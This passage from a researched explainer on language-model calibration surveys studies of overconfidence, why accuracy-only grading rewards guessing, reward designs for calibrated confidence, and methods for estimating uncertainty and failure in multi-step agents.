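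On the questions nobody could be expected to answer, the better models reported 25% confidence but were right much more often than that. Perhaps some options were more plausible than others, and the models favored those without raising their confidence.

The test has other limits. All three runs used the same 200 questions, so small differences among the top-scoring models may not recur with new questions. Some models refused to answer some questions, mostly citing copyright when asked for a word from a book, and the researchers scored each refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time, so its score partly reflects that rule.

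### Hard and easy questions

Michael and colleagues registered their plans in advance and tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models gave their preferred answers 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. This nine-point gap depends on the mix of questions. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the American law school entrance test, where they averaged 58.6% accuracy. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest were underconfident.

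Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. Suppose a model is right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, and states 70% confidence on all of them. On a test with equal numbers of each, it is perfectly calibrated overall, but 20 points underconfident on the easy questions and 20 points overconfident on the hard ones. A tester could make the same model look overconfident or underconfident by changing the share of hard questions.

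Comparing sets of questions can't isolate the effect of difficulty, because logic problems and science trivia differ in many other ways. Michael and colleagues therefore devised LifeEval, in which a model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables supply the true probability. The task gets harder as the margin narrows, and the prompt states the margin, so the model has all the information it needs to adjust its confidence.

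The models didn't adjust their confidence enough for the margin. With a one-year margin, they averaged 34.2% confidence when the true probability was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, they averaged 80.5% when the true probability was 92.0%.

The effect differed greatly in size between the five models sold as reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and the six ordinary chat models. The table's last column shows how much overconfidence rises as the best achievable accuracy falls, so a value near 1 means confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

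| Model or group | Score | Mean confidence | ECE | Rise in overconfidence with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, average | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.17 |
| Chat models, average | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 | 0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 3 (chat) | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

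Both groups guessed ages about equally well, and even perfect guesses would have scored only 56.8%, so the difference was almost entirely in their confidence. The reasoning models' confidence also had a correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. This isn't a clean test of reasoning, because the chat group included older and smaller models, and the researchers prompted both groups to think step by step. ConfidenceBench found a smaller benefit within GPT-5, where only the effort setting changed. The Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but did not improve further at high effort (0.121).

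LifeEval is also an unusual task. The models may have seen the life tables in training, and the difficulty of real questions is rarely so obvious. In the other sets, Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which cut the logic problems from 230 to 86. They also discarded 54 replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their plan had no way to score them. This removed some expressions of doubt from a study of overconfidence, but too few to change the averages much.

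### Calibration before and after instruction tuning

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. They then train this base model to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured how the second stage affects calibration in six open models, using the token probabilities of the options in MMLU exam questions. The table gives the ECE of each base model, the tuned model with the same plain prompt, and the tuned model in the usual chat format.

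| Model | Base | Tuned | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning made every model more accurate but worse calibrated, and the chat format added a little to both effects. These figures cover the probabilities of all four options, so they aren't comparable with an ECE for the top answer alone. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite two explanations for the worse calibration from earlier work. Leng and colleagues found that the reward models used in tuning, which stand in for human raters, tend to score confident answers higher whether or not they are right. Xiao and colleagues attributed the problem to training that concentrates probability on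 the preferred answer at the expense of alternatives that could be correct.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a model is more confident in an answer presented as its own. They placed each of the four options in turn in either the model's previous reply or the user's message, and asked the model how likely that option was to be right. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's reply, by 16 points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with phrases such as "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with smaller gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points. The researchers therefore recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is.

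That is easy to try, but the experiment is less natural than the paper's title suggests. In the multiple-choice test, three of every four "own" answers were wrong options that the researchers had inserted, including many the model would never have chosen. The prompts also differed slightly in wording, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other. Tests on open questions avoid the first problem and showed smaller gaps, between 8 and 20 points on average for an open version of the exam questions. Lowering confidence on every answer would reduce the ECE of any overconfident model, as temperature scaling does. The researchers don't report whether their change also separates right answers from wrong ones better. On easy questions, where models tend to be underconfident, it could make calibration worse.

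Asking a model to reconsider can lead it to abandon a correct answer. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, found this in some of the four models they challenged with "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!" on 200 reasoning and mathematics questions.

### Two newer models

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a September audit of models from six companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. Sánchez wrote 41 questions about an invented set of financial documents and asked each one three times. With only the relevant documents to read, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers, averaging 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence in 97 answers, averaging 94.5%, and 94.8% of those were right. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, Fable 5 became slightly overconfident in the answers where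 it stated at least 90% confidence, averaging 93.5% confidence and 88.9% accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol remained overconfident, by about 17 points.

This is weak evidence for comparing the two models. Sánchez found that his automatic marker had rejected correct answers written in a different form, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". A more lenient marker changed 46 of nearly 1,470 marks, and he ruled two of the 41 questions defective. Across the six models, 72% of the wrong answers given with the full set of documents had at least 80% confidence, but a provisional re-marking lowered that to about 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol was probably overconfident on these questions, since 21 of its 123 answers in the easier condition were marked wrong and its confidence implied about two errors. The exact gap is uncertain, and Sánchez declines to rank the models.

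### Why pretraining produces errors on rare facts

Overconfidence would do less harm if models declined to answer when they were unsure. *Why language models hallucinate*, a September 2025 preprint, gives an example of a model guessing instead. The preprint's lead author, Adam Kalai, asked an open model for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

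Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published the final version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature*. Three of the four authors were at OpenAI when they did the work. They argue that pretraining produces hallucinations even if the training text contains no falsehoods, and that the usual way of grading models then discourages developers from removing them.

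The first half of the argument compares writing a true statement with recognising one. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the source of the training text and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test. It labels a statement valid if the probability it gives that statement is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

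error rate when generating ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

Here m is the share of test statements that the model labels wrongly, and V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model and the source of its training text produce statements above the 1/E threshold.

A birthday that never appears in the training text shows how the formula works. With no pattern to learn from, the model can only give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 possible errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability falls just below it, and the model labels them all as errors. It mislabels only the true date, so m is 0.5. V is 1 and δ is 0, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

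A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors. This is consistent with the theorem, because δ would be large. But the model would be bad at predicting text that does contain answers, which is what pretraining rewards. If δ isn't zero, the model could improve its log score by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, so training tends to push δ towards zero. Putting more "I don't know" into the training text doesn't remove the problem, because the model also learns how often such text goes on to give a date.

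Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration. It concerns how often the model produces certain texts, not how confident it is in an answer. When they write that a model which has stopped hallucinating should be "poorly calibrated", they mean that it no longer imitates the frequencies in its training text, though the confidence it states could still be well calibrated.

How often a model lacks a fact depends on how rare the facts are. Kalai and colleagues' theorem implies that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should give wrong answers about at least 20% of birthdays, apart from small corrections. The model may well have memorised the birthdays it saw once, but their share estimates how many facts the text leaves out. CPQ uses the same rule to estimate the probability of answers missing from a sample. Models rarely get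 the capitals of countries wrong because those facts appear often.

The theorem applies to a simplified world in which facts are independent of one another and each can be written in only one way. It also doesn't cover every kind of hallucination. Authors mention their publications in many places, so references to books and articles should seldom appear only once in the training data, yet models often invent them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way of storing a list of titles. They similarly attribute mistakes in counting letters to the fact that models process tokens instead of letters.

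### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but it hasn't done so reliably. According to the second half of the argument, this is because benchmarks reward guessing. Most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing therefore never lowers the expected score, and a guess with a 10% chance of being right adds 0.1 points on average.

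OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower, so a leaderboard based on accuracy ranks it below o4-mini.

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is an old one in human examinations, charging for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold chosen by the examiner. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

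p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should give it. At 75% the expected score is zero, and at 60% it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% | At 80% | At 95% |
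|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Giving 75% credit for an abstention and none for an error creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3 points per error. Under either scheme, a model also loses points by abstaining too often. With the penalty, a model that would get 90% of the questions right averages 0.6 points per question if it answers them all and zero if it declines them all.

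AI researchers have also penalized errors before, but usually without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues want the question itself to state the rule, which they call an open rubric. The right threshold depends on the use, since a wrong guess about an acronym matters less than one about the weight a lift can carry. Stating the rule also lets researchers check whether a model abstains more as the penalty for errors rises.

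### A test of the penalty on four models

Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on SimpleQA with a simple check. The model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows results for prompts that didn't mention scoring. The share of wrong answers was calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty of 1, so rounding may make it off by a point.

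| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, the check raised the scores of all four models, with GPT-5's rising from 0.05 to 0.28.

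Most of that change comes from the penalty itself, since these models had not been told that errors would be penalized. Stating the rule also helped without the check. A stated penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, because the models abstained more. Adding the check raised the scores to 0.30 and 0.26.

The stated penalties also revealed overconfidence. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models, which were among the leading models of late 2025, scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right, although the prompt had told it to answer only when it was more than 75% confident.

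Kalai and colleagues report that the check helped at every stated penalty, including zero. But at zero they used a different procedure, which picks the better of two answers and never abstains. The accuracy gains there, such as Grok 4's rise from 0.49 to 0.51, are therefore evidence for that procedure rather than for the check.

### Objections to the incentive argument

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that even if pretraining makes errors unavoidable, hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can abstain. This is partly right, since the theorem applies to models that imitate their training text, and later training can change that. But a model can abstain at the right moments only if something in it separates the facts it has learned from those it hasn't. The methods in the previous section do this imperfectly, and least well for errors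 that a model makes every time.

A more serious doubt is whether accuracy rankings cause models to guess. Kalai and colleagues show that these rankings would penalise a cautious model, but they didn't train any models, so they haven't shown that the rankings are why models guess or that changing them would make models stop. Developers choose the rewards in their own training, so they don't have to wait for outside benchmarks to change. GPT-5-mini abstains often despite the rankings, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Kalai and colleagues reply that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, designs and finished models, so a bias in the scores affects all of these decisions. That is plausible, but nobody has measured these incentives.

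Stated penalties also differ from ordinary use because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. A model could learn to be careful only when a prompt mentions a penalty. A benchmark with hidden penalties suited to each question would test whether a model can judge how much an error matters, but someone would have to decide how bad each error is. Using both kinds of test would be better than using only one.

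Finally, the proposed scoring allows only answering or abstaining, though a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1962, but check it" can be more useful than either a bare date or a refusal. A single threshold t also shows only whether the model's confidence was above or below t. At t = 0.75, a model that acts as if it were 76% sure looks the same as one that acts as if it were 99% sure.

### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

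Scoring a model at many thresholds solves that last problem, and it leads to a rule that developers could use in training. Suppose an abstention earns t points, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, and the model answers whenever its confidence is above t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its score is

(1 + accuracy − Brier score)/2

For example, at 80% confidence, a right answer has a Brier score of 0.04 and earns 0.98, while a wrong answer has a Brier score of 0.64 and earns 0.18.

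Reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model's successful attempts, often uses right-or-wrong rewards on problems with checkable answers. Stated confidence then has no effect on the reward, so training gives the model no reason to make it accurate. Subtracting the Brier score changes this. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected value of accuracy minus the Brier score is

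p² − (p − q)²

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p. That reward rises with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Both parts of the reward are necessary because, with the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer to every question and stating 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, this strategy gets zero, while an answer with a 60% chance of being right gets 0.36 on average if the model states 60%.

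Researchers have tried several ways to improve calibration. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Lin and colleagues showed in 2022 that fine-tuning can teach a model to state probabilities that match its accuracy well. Leng and colleagues later corrected the reward model's bias toward confident answers, and Xiao and colleagues added calibration to the goals of fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues used a base model's better-calibrated probabilities to correct those of its tuned version, a method that doesn't require labelled answers.

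Like recalibration, a calibration reward needs questions with known answers, and it may work less well on questions unlike those. Developers also have to keep the reward strong enough that later training on human ratings doesn't undo its effect.

### Reasoning training and abstention

Reasoning models were better calibrated on LifeEval, but they may be worse at declining questions that have no answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues that tests whether models abstain on many kinds of unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues found that training for reasoning can make models abstain less and hallucinate confidently.

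These findings don't necessarily conflict. LifeEval and ConfidenceBench require a model to answer and to estimate how likely its answer is to be right, whereas AbstentionBench tests whether a model declines to answer when it should. Training on mathematics problems that all have solutions could well improve the first skill and weaken the second, because the model is never rewarded for declining. The models tested in AbstentionBench are also more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

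A good result on one kind of test therefore doesn't reliably predict the result on the other. A hospital that wants a model to refer uncertain cases to a doctor would have to include questions with missing or contradictory information in its own trials and count how often the model answers them anyway. Sánchez's audit didn't score abstention, and none of the six models declined any question in it.

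## Uncertainty in agents that act over many steps

An agent that rebooks a flight has more chances to go wrong than a model that answers one question. It can make a mistake when it reads the request, looks up the booking, checks the fare rules, picks a new flight or issues the refund. Researchers call the record of these steps the agent's trajectory, and they usually mark it as a whole as a success or a failure. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) collected 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and agents, and found almost none about agents before 2024. Many methods for agents are therefore adapted from methods for single answers.

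### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and one failed step ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then 0.99ⁿ, or about 90% for 10 steps, 61% for 50 and 37% for 100. To complete 100 steps nine times out of ten, the agent would need a success rate of 99.9% per step. At 99% per step, requiring an 80% chance of completing the task instead of 50% shortens the longest feasible task by about two-thirds, from 69 steps to 22.

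In practice, an agent's steps aren't independent, because it acts on its own earlier output. Suppose one run in 50 goes wrong halfway through a 100-step task, and every later step in that run fails. Across all runs, 99% of steps still succeed, but 98% of runs succeed, compared with 37% if the steps were independent. For a given average step accuracy, errors that spread within a run are concentrated in fewer runs, so more runs are free of errors.

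Agents can also correct mistakes, for example by repeating a failed search. If an agent corrects nine out of ten errors, an error rate of 1% per step effectively falls to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

Multiplying the steps' confidences can also overestimate the task's chance of success. Lin and colleagues imagine two steps that depend on the same coin toss. If both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the task always fails. Each step succeeds half the time in both cases, so a confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated for each step. Multiplying gives 25%, but the true chance is 50% in the first case and zero in the second.

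The correct product uses conditional probabilities:

P(task succeeds) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

Here q_t is the probability that step t succeeds given that every earlier step did. The formula holds no matter how the steps depend on each other, provided that the agent can't repair a failure. Estimating the later terms takes a lot of data, because only runs with no earlier error can be used. With a 1% risk of failure at each step, only about 370 of 1,000 runs would reach step 100 without an error.

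Multiplying an agent's stated confidence across steps creates another problem, because overconfidence compounds. If an agent states 99% confidence at each of 100 independent steps but succeeds at only 98% of them, the product implies a 37% chance of success when the real chance is 13%. Lin and colleagues looked for both compounding overconfidence and errors that cluster in the same runs. When models answered chains of questions, overconfidence dominated and the product of their stated confidence was too high. In ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, errors clustered, so the product of the measured step success rates was too low beyond the first few steps. Both models tested in ALFWorld showed this clustering, but only one of the four question-answering conditions did, and only weakly.

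### The next action, the whole task and inherited errors

Uncertainty about the next action reflects how many different things the agent might do next. It can be high even when nothing is wrong, for example when two search queries would work equally well. Uncertainty about the outcome is the chance that the whole task will fail.

Inherited uncertainty comes from earlier steps. If an agent misreads a non-refundable ticket as refundable at step 2, issuing the refund may look like the obvious action at step 8. The agent's uncertainty about its next action is then low, although the task is already going wrong. The same can happen when an agent saves a guess to memory without recording how confident it was, and later reads it back as a fact.

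Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested how well uncertainty about an agent's next action predicts whether the run succeeds. On airline customer-service tasks, they held the preceding conversation fixed and sampled only GPT-4o mini's next action. The resulting scores separated successful runs from failed ones with an AUROC of at most 0.588. Rerunning the whole task several times and comparing the runs seemed to give a stronger signal.

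The quality of an outcome estimate can also change during a task. Underconfidence early in a run and overconfidence later can cancel out in pooled figures, so Lin and colleagues propose measuring calibration separately at each checkpoint. In their tests of four models over up to 50 steps, pooling hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the run. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the step number, which weakens the case for monitoring agents by asking them how confident they are.

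### Averaging, minimum, first and last scores

The simplest way to score a trajectory is to take the average of its step scores, or the lowest, first or last one. As with token probabilities, an average can hide one very low score. The lowest score makes sense if one bad step ruins the task, but it raises a false alarm if the agent corrects that step.

Bouchard and Chauhan compared these rules for five models on four sets of tool-use tasks. In three, the agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecoms tasks, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.73 averaged over the steps and 0.23 taken from the first step alone. For GPT-4o mini, the lowest step score, adjusted for length, had an AUROC of 0.72 on the shop tasks and 0.24 on the telecoms tasks. Of 240 AUROC results for token-probability scores, 91 were below 0.5.

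An AUROC below 0.5 means the score tends to rank runs in the wrong order. *From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, an AUROC of 0.205 for sequence probability on airline tasks with Qwen3.5-27B. In a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one failed run, the failed run would have the higher probability about four times out of five. Verbalised confidence had an AUROC of 0.485, which is close to chance. The reversal may occur because sequence probability falls as outputs get longer, which could favour runs in which the agent gave up early.

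Reversing the score would give an AUROC of about 0.795, but a developer would need results from similar tasks to know to reverse it. The figure of 0.205 is also doubtful. In the same test, a random score had an AUROC of 0.441 instead of the expected 0.5. Ma and colleagues' main results give sequence probability an AUROC of 0.547 for the same model on the whole benchmark. A plain average over airline, retail and telecoms tasks couldn't reach 0.547 even if the telecoms result were perfect.

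However, some reversals are probably real. In 21 of Bouchard and Chauhan's 240 results, the whole 95% interval was below 0.5, whereas chance alone would produce about six such results. Their averages for each type of score, shown below, are optimistic because they use the best-performing variant of that type for each model and set of tasks.

| Type of score | Extra work per task | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
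|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Agent assesses its own transcript | One request | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement of final messages | Three more runs, plus comparisons | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Agreement of actions | Three more runs | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Agreement of outcomes, judged by another model | Three more runs and three judgements | 0.686 | 0.868 |

On average, asking the agent to assess its transcript worked almost as well as running the task three more times and took far less compute. But P(True), one version of this self-assessment, had AUROCs between 0.225 and 0.659 on the airline tasks, depending on the model. Agreement between runs is less reliable when an agent usually fails. GPT-4o mini completed only 11% of the telecoms tasks, so the judge was mostly comparing failures with each other, and its AUROC was 0.342. The airline set has only 50 tasks, and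 a typical 95% interval across the larger comparisons was about 0.10 either side of the estimate, so many of the differences between methods could be due to chance.

### Modelling how steps affect each other

Several newer methods try to account for how errors spread. SAUP weights each step's uncertainty according to the situation, so uncertainty about issuing a refund can count for more than uncertainty about wording a greeting. UProp samples alternative paths and separates the uncertainty of the current decision from the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps.

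Another method that Lin and colleagues describe treats the agent as moving between a few states until it succeeds or fails. Suppose an agent that is on track has a 20% chance of finishing at each step and a 10% chance of going off track. An agent that is off track has a 30% chance of recovering and a 10% chance of failing for good. Otherwise, the agent stays in the same state. If r is the chance of eventual success from on track and s the chance from off track, then

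r = 0.2 + 0.7r + 0.1s

s = 0.3r + 0.6s

The solution is r = 89% and s = 67%. If the agent could never recover, s would be zero and r would fall to 67%. Unlike multiplication, this method accounts for recovery, but developers have to define the states and estimate how often the agent moves between them.

Ma and colleagues' own method, RUPA, represents the trajectory as a graph in which each message, tool call or tool result is a point, linked to the earlier points it depends on. Uncertainty passes along these links and adds to the uncertainty of the current step. A link between near-identical actions has a weight of 0.95, compared with 0.35 for a link that reflects only the order of the steps. The weight falls by a fifth with each further step back. Other things being equal, an action repeated from four steps ago counts for more than the step just before. This suits agents that get stuck,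 and Ma and colleagues found a lot of repetition in failed runs.

RUPA was tested with six models on customer service, command-line work and general research tasks. The table gives the average AUROC across these three kinds of task for four of the models. Tracer is another method that combines signals from the whole run.

| Method | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma4-31B | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
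| Sequence probability | 0.566 | 0.818 | 0.464 | 0.685 |
| SAUP | 0.595 | 0.842 | 0.520 | 0.670 |
| Tracer | 0.608 | 0.823 | 0.525 | 0.694 |
| UProp | 0.588 | 0.836 | 0.567 | 0.669 |
| RUPA | 0.656 | 0.861 | 0.577 | 0.718 |

RUPA had the best average for all six models, though not the best result on every benchmark. On customer service with GPT-OSS-120B, for example, UProp's AUROC was 0.716 and RUPA's was 0.577. The graph seems to help, since replacing its links with random ones lowered the average for MiniMax-M2.7 from 0.718 to 0.681.

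The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of method. Plain sequence probability on Gemma4-31B beat RUPA on each of the other three models in the table. The main comparison also left out the agent's own final confidence, which takes little compute and did well in other tests. Bouchard and Chauhan tried simplified methods inspired by SAUP on customer-service tasks, and the best averaged only 0.434. The evidence for elaborate propagation methods therefore still comes largely from tests by the people who designed them.

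### When confidence begins to predict failure

A warning halfway through a task would save more time than one at the end. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such warnings work, using three sets of research questions that took an average of 14 to 32 steps of searching and reading. The agents ran on five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters and stated their confidence at every step.

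| Measure | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Average stated confidence | 77% | 65% |
| ECE | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Share of runs below 80% confidence that failed | 68% | 95% |
| Share of failed runs that were below 80% confidence | 62% | 46% |

Halfway through a run, no measure had an average AUROC above 0.60, and even at 90% of the way all were below 0.70. Combining five measures didn't help. A halfway warning at the 80% threshold was right 68% of the time, hardly better than flagging every run, which would have been right 62% of the time on average. The agents were also badly overconfident. Their average confidence halfway was 77%, but only 31% of the runs in the calibration analysis succeeded. Final confidence separated successful runs from failed ones well, but it was still too high.

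Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent drops one line of search and starts another. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent web searching, 87% of runs included at least one switch, and runs averaged 8.5 switches. An agent's confidence in a search it later abandons does little to predict whether its final answer is correct. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 before the last switch and reached 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after it. However, steps after the last switch are also closer to the end, when the agent has more evidence, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of switching.

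In command-line tasks, agents change files as they go, so early mistakes tend to persist. Agents also switched approach less often in these tasks than in research tasks. Halfway through the command-line tasks, stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 for predicting failure in three models. According to the paper's subtitle, early uncertainty "cannot predict failure" in long tasks, but the results support that only for research tasks.

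### Reliability as repeated success

Even a good estimate for one run leaves open whether the agent would succeed again. Suppose an agent completes 90% of its tasks. If it always fails on the same tenth of them, 90% of tasks will succeed in all of five runs. If it fails at random, only 59% will. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with a consistency score, the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

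where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so an agent that never succeeds is perfectly consistent. Chance alone produces a score of about 0.2 when an agent with a 50% success rate runs each task five times.

This is one of twelve measures they propose. Others cover the order of actions, the variation in cost, and robustness to changed conditions. For robustness to rewording, they divide accuracy on reworded requests by normal accuracy and cap the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75.

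Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline tasks. They turned off random sampling where the models allowed it, but outcomes still varied between runs. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Most coped well when the researchers made tools fail, but many did worse when a request was reworded, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan".

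Overall reliability improved only a little over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on the assistant tasks. Calibration improved noticeably, but discrimination on the assistant tasks did not, and for some of the newest models discrimination got worse. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a problem.

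The airline set is small because an earlier audit found errors in 24 of the original 50 tasks. Removing the faulty tasks especially improved measured calibration, because an agent that solves a task but is marked wrong looks overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but this is only partly true, because an agent that completed every task every time would have to be perfectly consistent.

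They leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster, such as an agent deleting a database. For agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory, Pan and colleagues would add recoverability and governability to the list.

### Asking, retrying, stopping and handing over

The right response depends on why the agent is uncertain. If the request is ambiguous, the agent can ask the user. If it lacks a fact, it can search. If a tool seems unreliable, it can repeat the query or try another source. If it made a mistake early on, it may need to go back and make a new plan.

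KnowNo uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. It builds a prediction set of possible next actions, and the robot proceeds if the set contains one action and asks if it contains several. The coverage guarantee applies to each decision separately. With 95% coverage and 20 independent decisions, there is a 64% chance that at least one set leaves out the right action.

For research tasks, Li and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish and restarting it if its confidence is low. They compared two existing methods on two models. One paused the agent to reflect whenever its confidence fell below 80%. The other let the agent finish and, if its final confidence was below 90%, warned it that its answer was probably wrong and restarted it. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy on all three sets of questions. Restarting is harmless if the agent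 has only read web pages, but it can't undo actions such as issuing a refund or sending an email.

An agent can also compare several possible actions before taking one. Ma and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B choose the action with the lowest RUPA uncertainty, and its success rate on command-line tasks was 21.3%, compared with 10.5% for random choice. Comparing actions this way helps even if the uncertainty estimate can't predict the final outcome well, because it only has to rank the actions available at each step.

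Whether an agent should stop or hand over a task depends on how harmful a failure would be as well as how likely it is. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong person. The risk of error might be 10% in both cases, but only the email is likely to justify an interruption. Handing the task to another agent may not help much if both use the same underlying model, since they may make the same mistake.

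A person can usually help most before an agent does something irreversible, but in research tasks the agent's confidence became reliable only at the end. If the same is true of agents that issue refunds or send emails, a general confidence threshold would often trigger human review too late. Developers could instead require human approval for particular actions, however confident the agent is.

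## Using uncertainty in high-stakes decisions

A rule that a person must approve every refund doesn't need a probability estimate, but reviewers then spend as long on obvious refunds as on doubtful ones. Hospitals can't review scans this way because they have too few specialists to study every one at length. The argument for calibrated uncertainty is that it helps people focus on the cases where an error is likely and would do the most harm.

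### From a probability to an action

Missing a cancer usually does more harm than recalling a healthy woman for another test, so a doctor deciding whether to recall a patient needs to know how probable cancer is. If a model gives the wrong probability, the doctor may make the wrong decision, even if the model ranks all the patients correctly by risk.

Suppose a missed case costs nine units of harm, treating a healthy patient costs one, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of disease is p, the expected cost is 9p without treatment and 1 − p with it, so treatment is better when p is above 10%. In general, the threshold is

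t = (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

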